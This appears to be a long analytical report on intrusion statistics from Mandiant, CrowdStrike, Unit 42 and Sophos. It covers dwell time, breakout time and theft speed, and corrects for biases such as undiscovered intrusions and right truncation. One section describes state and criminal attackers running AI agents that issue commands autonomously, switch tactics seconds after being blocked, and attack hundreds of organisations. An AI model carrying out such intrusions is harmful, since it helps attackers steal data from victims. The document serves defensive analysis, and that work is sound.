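The number of very short cases did fall, by about 21. Ransomware seems to be the reason. Its share of Mandiant's investigations fell from 21% in 2024, according to Cybernexum's *M-Trends 2025* (a secondary summary), to 13% in 2025. The share of ransomware cases that ended within a week also fell, from 56.5% to 48.1%.

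| Cases that lasted a week or less | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | about 50 | 26 |
| Everything else | about 142 | 145 |

Outside ransomware, then, Mandiant had about as many very short cases as before. Its median dwell time probably rose mainly because it investigated fewer fast ransomware attacks, so the rise is weak evidence that defenders became worse at detection.

This rise could also be due to chance. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the 2025 median is the length of the 187th shortest case. If the cases between one and two weeks were spread evenly, that case lasted 10 or 11 days, so the interval includes the 2024 median or comes close to it.

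Median dwell time rose from 10 to 12 days in the Americas and from 6 to 15 in Asia and the Pacific, but fell from 27 to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which makes a single global cause less likely. The figure for Asia and the Pacific is based on about 50 cases a year. Mandiant attributes the rise there partly to espionage and partly to criminals who spent months studying a company's payments before diverting one.

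### Did outsiders take longer to warn victims?

Mandiant also reports that the median dwell time for cases reported from outside rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and calls the increase significant. But the two figures seem to measure different things, so they may not show that victims waited twice as long for a warning. A delay like that would be bad news for any organisation that relies on the government to tell it about spies.

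Mandiant's older figures for outside reports combine warnings from other organisations with announcements by the attacker. Cyber Daily quotes the 2024 breakdown, in which 57% of victims learned of the intrusion from outside: 43% from another organisation and 14% from the attacker. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives separate medians for 2024 of 26 days when another organisation gave the warning and five days when the attacker did. The combined median of 11 days lies between the two.

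Mandiant's chart by detection source gives a median of 26 days for warnings from other organisations in both 2024 and 2025. Its table of yearly figures gives 25 days for all outside reports in 2025, but the table almost certainly leaves out cases announced by the attackers for that year while including them for 2024. Attackers announced more than a quarter of the outside cases in 2025, with a median of seven days, so including them should have pulled the combined figure well below 25. The one-day difference between the chart and the table may be a slip or rounding.

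The combined median probably did rise, though by less than the table suggests. Mandiant's regional medians for 2025, which still appear to count both kinds of report, are 17 days in the Americas, 21 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 38 in Asia and the Pacific. About 70% of the cases come from the Americas, so the global median would be roughly 20 days. It could rise from 11 to 20 even though the median for other organisations' warnings didn't change and the median for attackers' announcements rose by only two days. Attackers' announcements tend to come early and other organisations' warnings late, so relatively few cases may lie in between, and a small shift can then change the combined median a lot.

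### Is three days a decrease?

Sophos announced in 2025 that its overall median dwell time was down to two days. A year later the median had risen to three days, but Sophos wrote that dwell time had "stabilized" and, in the next sentence, called this a "decrease".

The balance between the two services can't explain the rise. In 2024, ransomware made up 65% of IR cases, 29% of MDR cases and 40% of all cases, which implies that about 69% of the cases came from MDR customers. The proportion in the new report is also 69%, so the change was in the dwell time within each service.

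| Median dwell time | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IR | 7 days | 5 days |
| MDR | 1 day | 2 days |
| All | 2 days | 3 days |

IR cases became shorter, which may be what Sophos meant by "decrease". But MDR cases became longer, and there were more than twice as many of them as IR cases, so the overall median rose. A median of one or two days can double when a fairly small number of cases last slightly longer, so this isn't strong evidence that Sophos' monitoring got worse.

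The improvement in incident response cases is also uncertain. Most of it came from cases without ransomware, whose median fell from 11.5 days to six. Sophos' new hourly investigations would affect those cases most, and adding Secureworks' cases changed the mix of cases again.

One of Sophos' measurements also suggests that attackers have sped up more than defenders have. Attackers made their first attempt on Active Directory much sooner after getting in than the year before, but the time from that attempt to detection rose by 16%.

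## How fast do intruders move once they are inside?

In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to a second one. Stealing data took much longer, with a median of two days in Unit 42's cases and about three days in Sophos's. Intruders have become much faster at the first steps of an attack, but there is little sign that the typical theft takes less time than it used to.

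| Measure, from initial access | Type of figure | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off to a second criminal group (Mandiant) | Median | 22 seconds | Over 8 hours in 2022 |
| Breakout, fastest case (CrowdStrike) | Record | 27 seconds | Fastest so far |
| Breakout, criminals (CrowdStrike) | Mean | 29 minutes | 40% less time than in 2024 |
| Exfiltration, fastest quarter (Unit 42) | First quartile | 72 minutes | 75% less time than in 2024 |
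| First attempt on Active Directory (Sophos) | Median | 3.4 hours | About 70% less time than in 2024 |
| Exfiltration (Unit 42) | Median | 2 days | No 2024 figure alongside |
| Exfiltration (Sophos) | Typical case | 79 hours | Slightly more time than in 2024 |

### Breakout time since 2018

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) traces the measure back to 2018, when CrowdStrike reported an average of 1 hour 58 minutes. The company's 2019 report put the average for 2018 at 4 hours 37 minutes. *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (Kiteworks, 2026) gives an average of 98 minutes for 2021. *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports a speech in which Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, listed the next milestones as 62, 48 and 29 minutes.

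| Year of the intrusions | Average breakout time | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 118 minutes | Apparently all |
| 2018 | 277 minutes | All |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | Criminals |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | Criminals |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | Criminals |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | Criminals |

The first two averages include state intruders, so they can't be compared with the later ones, which cover only criminals. The average for criminals fell by 70% between 2021 and 2025.

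CrowdStrike describes the latest fall in average breakout time, from 48 minutes to 29, as a 65% increase in speed. This is correct, because 48 ÷ 29 is about 1.65, but the time fell by about 40%. A reader who took the figure to mean 65% less time would expect an average of about 17 minutes.

The 29-minute average is still the latest. CrowdStrike (2026) published a threat hunting report in August, but its summary of the findings has no newer average. The summary does include a case in which a criminal group, SNARKY SPIDER, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. In 2025, one intruder began copying data out within four minutes of initial access.

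Such records are weak evidence of a trend, because a record can only get shorter, and a company that monitors more intrusions every year will tend to see a new one even if attackers don't get faster. Thefts this fast may also involve no breakout. SNARKY SPIDER phones employees, tricks them into giving up access, and takes data from online business applications. Anyone who controls the right account can download the data without moving to a second machine.

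### Are state intruders faster than criminals?

CrowdStrike's best-known comparison of state and criminal intruders is a ranking it published in 2019. According to the figures usually quoted from it, the average breakout time in 2018 was about 19 minutes for Russian state groups, about four hours for Chinese state groups and nearly ten hours for criminals.

Criminals have since become much faster, averaging 98 minutes by 2021. CrowdStrike doesn't seem to have repeated the ranking, so there is no current average for state intruders to compare with the 29 minutes.

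Chinese groups may have been able to move much faster than their four-hour average. A few spies who wait a week before touching a second machine can raise a mean by hours, and waiting may be safer for someone who wants to stay hidden. The Russian figure is a better guide to how fast a state can move when it is in a hurry. If it is right, Russian groups were already faster in 2018 than the average criminal was in 2025. An AI developer therefore shouldn't assume that a state intruder would need at least 29 minutes.

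### The 1-10-60 rule

CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule allows one minute for detection, 10 for investigation and 60 for containment, with the aim of removing intruders before they reach a second machine. A team that used all the time allowed, one step after another, would need 71 minutes. That is 47 minutes less than an average breakout time of 118 minutes, but 42 minutes more than an average of 29 minutes.

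The mean also limits how often such a team could succeed. If more than 48% of breakouts had taken an hour or longer, the average would have exceeded 29 minutes even if all the others had been instantaneous. So at least half of the criminals who broke out in 2025 did it within an hour. Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter adversary operations, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead".

At breakout, the intruder has reached a second machine but may still be far from anything valuable. Defenders who miss the breakout usually have more time to prevent a theft, if they can act on what they detect.

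The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit run by volunteers, published its response times after attackers broke into its ticketing system in September 2026. It detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, then took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine hours to contain the attack. Detection took up about 1% of the time to containment, so even instant detection would have made little difference. A target that covered only detection would have made DIVD look well prepared despite its slow response. DIVD's volunteers had to gather in person, and a company with security staff on duty all night should respond much sooner.

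### How long does a theft take?

In 2025, intruders in the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases began or completed a confirmed theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. A change in only a few cases in every hundred could account for this drop, which was publicized as a fourfold acceleration.

| Unit 42's cases | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts in under 60 minutes | 19% | 22% |
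| Time within which 25% of thefts occurred | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |

In 2024, 19% of thefts took less than an hour and 25% took 285 minutes or less, so between 19% and 25% took 72 minutes or less. That share was 25% in 2025, so it grew by at most about six percentage points. The cutoff for the fastest quarter of thefts still fell from 285 minutes to 72, because few thefts take between one and five hours and a small increase in the share of fast thefts can therefore lower the cutoff by hours.

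The increase from 19% to 22% could also be due to chance. Even if Unit 42 had timed 750 thefts in each year, which is more than it could have, chance alone could produce a four-point difference between shares of this size.

Unit 42's report gives figures for both years for the fastest quarter of intrusions, but only the 2025 figure for the median. If the median had also fallen by three quarters, Unit 42 would probably have reported it.

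Sophos' figures show that the early steps of an attack have sped up but the later ones haven't. In 2025, attackers first tried to get into Active Directory, the central account system, after a median of 3.4 hours, down from 11 hours in the previous year's report by Shier and colleagues. Exfiltration came about 79 hours after the start of the attack, compared with 73 hours the year before. The two exfiltration figures may cover slightly different types of attack, so the increase probably means nothing.

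The Active Directory time fell from 11 hours to 3.4, a drop of about 70%, which Sophos describes as a 70% increase in speed. Calculated CrowdStrike's way, the increase in speed would be more than 200%. Readers who compare the two companies' percentages could easily conclude that the changes were about the same size.

Attackers who control the accounts still have to find the data worth stealing and copy it out. They may also wait for a quiet moment. In Sophos' cases, 88% of ransomware attackers started encrypting files outside normal working hours, and 79% of data thieves copied data out at those times. Nights and weekends make up 70% of the week if working hours are 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday, so ransomware gangs clearly prefer them, but data thieves prefer them only slightly. Waiting for nightfall would also take too little time to explain a delay of three days.

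A security team that reliably removed intruders within 24 hours would stop the typical theft in either company's figures, but it would be too late in more than a quarter of Unit 42's cases. Model weights may take longer to steal, depending on their size and the speed of the AI developer's outgoing connections.

### Why criminals hand over access in 22 seconds

Mandiant's median time for one criminal group to hand off access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a larger change than in any other measure.

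Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access on to others, such as ransomware gangs. They used to arrange the hand-off after getting in. According to Mandiant, they now increasingly install the second group's malware or network tunnel as part of the original infection. A script can do this in seconds, so the hand-off can happen much sooner.

The second group doesn't have to be at the keyboard when its malware arrives, so 22 seconds isn't a measure of how soon a victim's files are at risk. Defenders can no longer dismiss minor infections, because an alert about a malicious advert may be the only warning before a ransomware gang logs in. Mandiant advises its clients to give such alerts high priority. The 22-second figure has little bearing on a state intruder who breaks in and steals the data without a partner.

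### Did AI make intruders faster in 2025?

CrowdStrike and Unit 42 both name AI as a cause of the speed-up. CrowdStrike directly links the 29-minute average to AI and reports that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89% in 2025. One criminal group, PUNK SPIDER, used AI-generated scripts to steal credentials faster and erase evidence.

The 89% is a count of attacks, so it can't show that each attack took less time. It may also overstate how much AI contributed, since a group that adopts AI and attacks more often might have grown anyway. It would be most useful to compare the breakout times of intruders who used AI with those of intruders who didn't, but none of the four companies seems to have published that comparison.

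Unit 42 calls AI a "force multiplier" and cites the fall from 285 minutes to 72 as evidence of its effect. It also simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached exfiltration in 25 minutes. The simulation shows that this speed was possible, but not that attackers were reaching it with AI. In one real ransomware case, Unit 42 recovered scripts for deploying malware across hundreds of systems, and the unusually thorough comments suggested that a language model had helped write the scripts. Unit 42 acknowledges that much AI use happens on the attackers' own computers, where investigators can't see it. It found only limited evidence of large-scale AI use by states.

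Mandiant and Sophos are more sceptical about AI's role in attacks. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Sophos' responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the target reported before it did any harm.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mandiant's conclusion is about why break-ins succeed. An intruder who gets in through a careless employee could still use AI to move faster afterwards, and Mandiant reports that attackers are using AI to speed up their work. Sophos' count of one case is a minimum, because investigators can rarely prove that a model wrote a phishing email or a script.

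The longer history is a stronger reason to doubt that AI explains the faster breakouts. Breakout times among criminals had already fallen to 98 minutes in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. If the usual 2018 figure of nearly ten hours is right, that drop was larger than the one since. Attackers had other ways to save time, such as logging in with stolen passwords instead of installing malware.

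Stolen passwords don't fully explain the latest fall in average breakout time either. CrowdStrike (2026) found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025, only slightly more than the 79% SecurityBrief Asia reported for the year before. Yet the average fell by 40%, more than in any other recent year. AI may well have contributed, but a change in which criminals CrowdStrike encountered, or fewer very slow cases, could have too. Without a median or a count of cases, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

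### State intruders with AI agents

The evidence became much more direct in 2026, when investigators began to recover the attackers' AI agents. In these systems, a language model chooses the next step, issues the commands and reads the results. Meyers told Columbus that agents enter about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for people.

State intruders also use AI agents. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports Meyers's description of an intrusion by VAULT PANDA, a group linked to China. The group's agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds. Over 30 days, CrowdStrike tracked 26 attackers using agents, more than in the whole previous year.

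| Target | Attacker | What agents did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy system run by Amazon | Not named | A complete attack | 12 minutes 42 seconds |
| A healthcare organisation in Argentina | Not named | Stole five password hashes from a central server after switching tactics | 17 minutes |
| Not named | VAULT PANDA (China-linked) | 1,100 commands | 58 minutes |
| Schools and universities in Africa and Latin America | Chinese speakers | From the agent's installation to control of administrator accounts | 3 to 4 days |
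| More than 200 organisations | Vapor Panda (China-linked) | Attacks in at least 14 countries | 11 days |

The fastest time is the least realistic because it comes from a decoy, which has no staff and whose owner wants attackers to succeed so that it can study them. In the Argentine case, the agent tried another route to the central server within 29 seconds of security controls blocking its first attempt. A person might have needed many minutes to understand the failure and think of an alternative.

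The education case, which Kaspersky investigated and Zorz (2026) describes in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, shows that agents can speed up some stages of an intrusion but not others. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the agent, it secured its access and examined the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, the attackers moved to other machines, stole credentials and exported a database in less than an hour.

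By CrowdStrike's definition, the breakout time for this intrusion was probably more than two weeks. The attackers spent nearly all of that time waiting, and a faster agent can't shorten the wait if the people in charge choose to wait. An investigator who knew only the breakout time would rank the attackers among the slowest of the year and wouldn't know that defenders had only an hour to react.

Transcripts CrowdStrike recovered from the Vapor Panda campaign also show a human operator giving the agent instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from 2022 and a VPN key that apparently came from an email leak in 2024. The agent could get in quickly because someone had stolen or collected these keys years earlier.

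In this campaign, the intruders used a single control system to attack more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that they got into nine of them and continued their work there. A state with few skilled operators can now have them supervise many intrusions at once, so it may attack companies it would once have considered too unimportant. A leading AI developer was probably a priority target already, so the speed of each step is likely to be a greater danger to it than the number of organisations a state can attack.

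An agent's speed can also make it easier to detect. An agent that enters 1,100 commands in an hour creates far more activity for EDR to record than a patient human intruder would. The techniques are mostly familiar, and Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that agents left distinctive traces. A state intruder can tell an agent to work slowly, but this sacrifices some of the speed advantage. On edge devices, where EDR usually can't run, the extra activity may go unrecorded.

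These cases are also a biased sample. CrowdStrike discovered four of the attackers, including the one in Argentina, because they had left their agents' files in directories that anyone could open, a mistake that careful groups make less often. The recovered agents show that attackers can work this fast, but not how fast the typical intrusion was in 2026 or how the most skilled spies use AI.

### Is breakout time obsolete?

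Kurtz said in September 2026 that "breakout time is over" and that CrowdStrike would need another measure for its next report. The company's president, Michael Sentonas, went further and claimed there was no gap left to measure. Meyers says the company is still debating a replacement.

The cases from 2026 don't support Sentonas' claim. The agent in Argentina still took 17 minutes to steal its first password hashes from the central server, and the intruders in Kaspersky's case took weeks to spread. Breakout time could still be measured even if it fell to a few seconds. CrowdStrike also has a commercial reason to say that defenders have no time left, because it sells SafeMind, a set of AI models for automated defence that Kurtz introduced in the same speech.

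There are better reasons to stop relying on breakout time. It ends when the intruder reaches a second machine, regardless of where the valuable data is, and it doesn't apply to thefts from a single cloud account. Columbus lists several possible replacements, including the number of commands an attacker enters per hour and how long defenders take at each stage of their response. Counting commands would measure how quickly agents work, but an intruder can enter thousands without getting any closer to the data.

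Dropping the average breakout time now would also make AI's effect harder to judge. CrowdStrike has published it for criminals in a fairly consistent form since 2021, and the 2026 figure would be the first to cover a year in which attackers used AI agents widely. Publishing it with a median, a case count and a separate figure for state intruders would show whether agents have changed the typical intrusion or only the fastest ones.

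## Which intrusions never reach the figures, and how does that distort them?

An intrusion enters a security firm's figures only if somebody discovers it, the victim hires the firm and the firm keeps the case in its data. Many of the missing intrusions are unusually short or unusually long. The published median dwell time may therefore be longer than the true median for intruders in general, yet far shorter than the true median for skilled spies.

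### Where cases drop out

Many organisations catch intruders early and deal with them without outside help, so firms such as Unit 42 never see these cases. Leaving them out makes the published median dwell time too long.

Intrusions that nobody discovers have the opposite effect. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly analysis of breaches reported by many contributors, says that many victims don't yet know about their breaches and that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data. The intruder in a classified case is probably often another state's spy, and spies tend to stay longer than criminals.

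Other victims know about the attack but can't afford an outside firm, or don't call one. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined three lists of Dutch ransomware victims from 2019 to 2022: police reports, the records of the country's leading incident response firm, and the websites where gangs publish stolen data. It estimates that 59% of the attacks on companies with more than 50 employees were on none of the lists. The firm's records covered only about 9% of the estimated total. Incident response firms' records also over-represent larger organisations, which can afford the service.

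| Missing cases | Effect on the published median |
|---|---|
| The victim catches the intruder early and needs no help | Too long |
| Nobody ever discovers the intrusion | Too short |
| A government handles the case in secret | Probably too short |
| The victim can't pay for a firm or doesn't call one | Unclear |

The last effect is unclear. Small companies often lack monitoring, which lengthens dwell times, but they mainly attract criminals who soon reveal themselves, which shortens dwell times.

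### What undiscovered intrusions do to the median

Let u be the share of all intrusions that nobody ever discovers. These have no dwell time, but in a ranking of intrusions by time to detection they come after every discovered case, even if the intruder took everything they wanted in a week and left.

Suppose u is 20%. Out of 100 intrusions, defenders discover 80, and the other 20 go at the end of the list. The median for all 100 is then roughly the 50th discovered case, which is 62.5% of the way through the 80. In general, the median over all intrusions lies a fraction 0.5/(1−u) of the way through the discovered cases.

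In Mandiant's 2025 distribution, 61.6% of cases lasted 30 days or less, so the 62.5% point is just over 30 days.

| Share never discovered (u) | Point among the discovered cases | Median over all intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 14 days |
| 10% | 55.6% | About 3 weeks |
| 20% | 62.5% | Just over 30 days |
| 30% | 71.4% | 2 to 3 months |
| 43% | 87.7% | About 6 months |
| 50% or more | 100% or beyond | No finite median |

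If defenders never discover half or more of all intrusions, there is no length of time within which they find most of them.

Even when u is modest overall, it can also be very large for espionage. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, so hardly any of their completed attacks stay undiscovered. At a u of 20%, there would be about 103 undiscovered intrusions alongside Mandiant's estimated 412 cases. If all 103 were espionage, and 50 of Mandiant's cases were too, defenders would have missed two thirds of espionage intrusions. The published espionage median of 122 days would then describe only the third that were discovered.

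We can include early catches in the same calculation. If victims quickly catch a share e of all intrusions and never call a firm, the overall median is the (0.5−e)/(1−e−u) quantile of the firm's cases. When e is 20% and u is zero, that is the 37.5th percentile, which is under a week in Mandiant's data. When e and u are equal, their effects cancel out and the published median is correct.

Across all intruders combined, e is probably much larger than u, because companies regularly stop careless criminals without outside help. If so, the true median is shorter than 14 days. But u is probably larger than e for skilled state intruders, which is the case that matters to an AI developer.

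### Growth makes dwell times look shorter

Mandiant groups its cases by the year it identified them, not the year the intruder got in. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* (Park, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains how this kind of grouping distorts delays during an epidemic. While infections are rising, an unusually large share of the people who fall ill on a given day caught the disease recently, so their incubation periods are shorter on average than those of infected people in general.

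The same mathematics applies to intrusions. Let f(d) be the share of intrusions with a dwell time of d, and let g be the rate at which the number of new intrusions grows. A case discovered today after a time d began when new intrusions were e^(−gd) times as common as they are today, where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Among cases discovered today, the share with a dwell time of d is therefore proportional to f(d)·e^(−gd).

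For example, suppose half of all intrusions last one month, half last two years, and the number of new intrusions doubles every year. The two-year intrusions discovered today began when there were a quarter as many new intrusions as now, so they make up about 21% of today's discoveries instead of half.

The effect on Mandiant's median is probably small. If intrusions had grown for many years at 27% a year, the higher of CrowdStrike's two latest growth figures, reversing the formula on Mandiant's distribution would give a median of about 19 days instead of 14. This assumes that cases in the one-to-five-year band lasted two years on average. With growth of 4% a year, the correction is less than a day. Growth matters more for the longest intrusions, because the correction increases with d.

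### A one-off search mostly finds long stays

Sometimes a security company publishes the traces of a spying campaign, and many organisations search their networks for them at the same time. Such a search finds whoever is inside at that moment. An intruder who stays for two years is 24 times as likely to be there as one who stays for a month, so the chance of being found is proportional to the dwell time, d.

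If half of all intrusions last a month and half last two years, and their number is steady, 96% of the intrusions found in a big search will be two-year ones. The search cuts these short, on average halfway through, so their recorded dwell times average about one year instead of two. A year with several big searches can therefore produce a high median even if detection hasn't become worse.

### Recent intrusions haven't had time to become long cases

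An intrusion that began in June 2026 can't have a recorded dwell time of more than six months in December 2026. If it will go undetected for two years, it isn't in the figures yet. Statisticians call this right truncation. The data contain only intrusions that have already been discovered, so the long ones are missing from recent periods.

Right truncation affects figures grouped by the date of the break-in, as well as figures for new attacker groups and techniques. Attackers took up AI agents so recently that the known cases must be fairly short, and any state intruder quietly using an agent may not appear in the figures for years.

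Incident response figures are right-truncated because a firm has no record of a real intrusion that nobody has noticed. This differs from having an unfinished case on file. A tester who stages a break-in knows when it began and can record that nobody had noticed after 60 days, which still helps in estimating how long detection takes.

### How epidemiologists and insurers correct for delays

Epidemiologists met this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people with long incubation periods hadn't yet fallen ill. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the average incubation period that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 after correction for right truncation. The correction raised the quarantine that seemed necessary to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

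The correction accounts for the longest delay that could have been observed in each case. Someone infected five days before the data were collected could only have shown a delay of five days or less, so researchers compare that person's delay only with others of five days or less. They then fit a single curve to all the cases. Another approach is to group cases by when they ended and reverse the growth formula. Charniga and colleagues recommend the first approach where possible and warn against using both at once, because this tends to overestimate the delay early in an outbreak.

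Insurers have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but that customers haven't yet reported, which they call "incurred but not reported" claims. Their basic method, the chain ladder, uses older years to estimate what share of claims is still missing from recent years. The invented figures below apply it to intrusions.

| Year of break-in | Found within 1 year | Found in the 2nd year | Found in the 3rd year | Found so far | Corrected total |
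|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 2024 | 66 | 22 | Not yet known | 88 | 99 |
| 2025 | 72 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 72 | 108 |

Defenders found 80 of the 90 break-ins from 2023, or 89%, within two years. If the same share holds for 2024, the 88 found so far will rise to 99. Of the 168 break-ins from 2023 and 2024 that defenders found within two years, they found 126, or 75%, within the first year. The share of all break-ins found within one year is therefore 75% of 89%, or 67%, and at that rate the 72 known from 2025 will rise to 108. With this correction, the yearly totals rise from 90 to 99 to 108, while the raw totals fall from 90 to 88 to 72.

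*A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) describes a more flexible method for insurance claims that counts time backwards from the longest possible delay. This turns right truncation into a problem that standard statistical tools can handle.

None of these methods can estimate u. In the invented example, the correction assumes that defenders discover every break-in within three years. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, point out that none of the approaches they reviewed can handle delays longer than any yet observed. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) reports a similar limit for automatic alarms. Researchers can't get an unbiased estimate of the average time to an alarm from recordings of limited length unless they extrapolate beyond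 them.

### Corrections applied to data breaches

Sangari and Dallal applied a correction of this kind to a large private collection of American cyber incidents. The raw counts fell in the most recent years, but the corrected counts rose from 2016 onward. They tested the method by predicting how many incidents would be known a year later. The predictions based on data available at the end of 2017 were too low for recent months, while most of those based on data from the end of 2018 were too high.

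One difficulty is that the delays were changing. Sangari and Dallal split them into a short and a long group, and the short group's average rose from under 60 days in early 2016 to about 140 in early 2018. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) also found lengthening delays in breach notices from eight US states. After correcting for the delays, it found that the number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose.

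These delays run from the breach to its public report, so they include the time victims took to disclose it. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (Xu and Nguyen, 2022) separates the two stages in 2,123 notices sent to California's attorney general between 2012 and 2020. The median time to discovery was 20 days, and victims then took a median of 44 days to send the notice. The total delay can therefore grow without detection getting slower.

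*Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) shows how incomplete recent data can be. Of the 91 breaches from January 2022 that were public by the end of that year, only 5 had become public in the month they happened. But the study excludes every breach with a delay of more than a year, so it provides no evidence about the longest delays.

Most of these studies rely heavily on the notices that organisations must file by law when they lose personal information. Stolen designs or model weights may not contain any, so much espionage would never appear in the notices. No study seems to have corrected the dwell times of state intruders for unreported intrusions.

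### What could put a bound on u?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has tags, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the formula N = n₁n₂/n₁₂, where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two batches and n₁₂ is the number of fish in both. The formula assumes that every fish is equally likely to be caught and that the two catches are independent.

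Meurs and colleagues used a more elaborate version for ransomware, and their data show why the lists need to be independent. The police list had 48 attacks on large companies and the leak sites had 19, with 10 on both, so the simple formula gives 48 × 19 ÷ 10, or about 91 attacks. The incident response firm had 11, of which 10 were also on the police list. Combining those two lists gives only 53, which is impossible because the three lists together contained 57. The two lists weren't independent, because almost every large victim that hired the firm had also gone to the police. The full model, which allows for some links between lists, gives 138 attacks, with a 95% interval of about 112 to 180.

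Ransomware victims usually know about the attack, so this is an estimate of unreported cases, not undiscovered ones. Security companies could use the same method for espionage by comparing their lists of victims. But careful spies are harder for every company to find, so the lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low, making it a minimum for u.

A maximum for u has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on anyone detecting the intruder in the victim's network, such as the attackers' own records. Suppose police seize a spy group's server and find the names of 100 victims, 30 of which already knew about the intrusion. For that group, u is at most 70%, because some of the other victims might still have discovered it later. The files that CrowdStrike recovered from the Vapor Panda campaign are evidence of this type, and they would provide a maximum if we knew how many of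 the nine confirmed victims had already noticed the intrusion. However, groups that expose their records are probably also easier to detect, so their u may be lower than that of the best spies.

Government agencies that warn victims could collect similar evidence by counting how many already knew about the intrusion. Mandiant's figures can't provide this count because they only show who discovered each intrusion first. Simulated attacks can also provide evidence, since the testers know about every intrusion that the defenders miss.

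Breach notices give only indirect evidence of undetected intrusions. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, found that retail and other businesses reported breaches at a rate 2 to 12 times lower than other sectors, adjusted for sector size, yet hacking caused a larger share of their breaches than in any other sector. They infer that these businesses fail to detect many intrusions. This is plausible, but the stricter reporting rules for hospitals and banks may also explain part of the gap, and the comparison doesn't produce an estimate of u.

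So there is no good published basis for putting u for espionage at 20% rather than 70%.

### Can a biased series still show a trend?

A common reply is that a bias doesn't affect the trend if it stays the same every year. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too low still shows whether someone is gaining weight. Avanzi and colleagues rely on this argument when they use state breach notices. They define "reporting propensity" as the share of breaches that are reported, and choose data for which they can more confidently assume it was constant.

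The argument is fairly strong for Mandiant's long fall in dwell time. If u was 20% in both 2018 and 2025, the median over all intrusions fell from about five months to just over one. Cancelling out that improvement would have required u to rise from 20% to about 40%, or from zero in 2018 to about 30% now. Increases that large are possible, particularly if more intruders are hiding on edge devices, but they would mean attackers had become much better at hiding.

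A stable u isn't enough, because the share of early catches that victims handle alone must also stay the same, and the growth in Mandiant's short cases suggests it may not have. The published median also depends on how fast intrusions grow. If growth slowed permanently from 27% a year to 4%, the median would eventually rise by almost four days with no change in detection, which is more than the rise Mandiant reported for 2025.

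Better detection can raise the published median dwell time. Suppose defenders had found 40 more spies in 2025 who would otherwise have escaped discovery, each after more than six months. Adding them to Mandiant's 412 cases would raise the median from 14 days to about 20. A reader would infer that detection had slowed, even though defenders had missed fewer intruders.

A different selection of cases can also show a different trend. Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 243 days in 2012 to 24 in 2020. In the California notices that Xu and Nguyen studied, the median time to discovery went from zero to 21 days over the same years, with no steady pattern in between. The notices include accidental exposures as well as break-ins, and more than a third lack the dates needed to calculate a time to discovery, so they don't refute Mandiant's trend. But they are a reason not to assume that it holds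 for organisations outside Mandiant's caseload.

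## How long do state intruders stay hidden, and how are they found?

Half of the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for 122 days or more, compared with a median of 14 days across all its cases. In another set of cases, involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, suspected Chinese spies stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. A few state groups have stayed in a single network for five years or longer. The 122-day and 393-day figures both seem to rest on few cases, though, and defenders have caught some state intruders within days.

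### What the 122-day median leaves out

Mandiant doesn't publish how many espionage cases it had or how much their dwell times varied. A median of 122 days could mean that nearly every spy stayed for about four months, or that defenders caught almost half of the spies within a week and most of the others stayed for more than a year. An AI developer would have a reasonable chance of catching a spy early in the second scenario, but almost none in the first.

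Mandiant's overall distribution is compatible with both. Its percentages imply about 171 cases of all kinds that lasted a week or less, 110 that lasted between one and six months, and 25 that lasted more than a year. If there were 46 espionage cases, one for each espionage group Mandiant's investigators encountered, they could fit into these totals either way.

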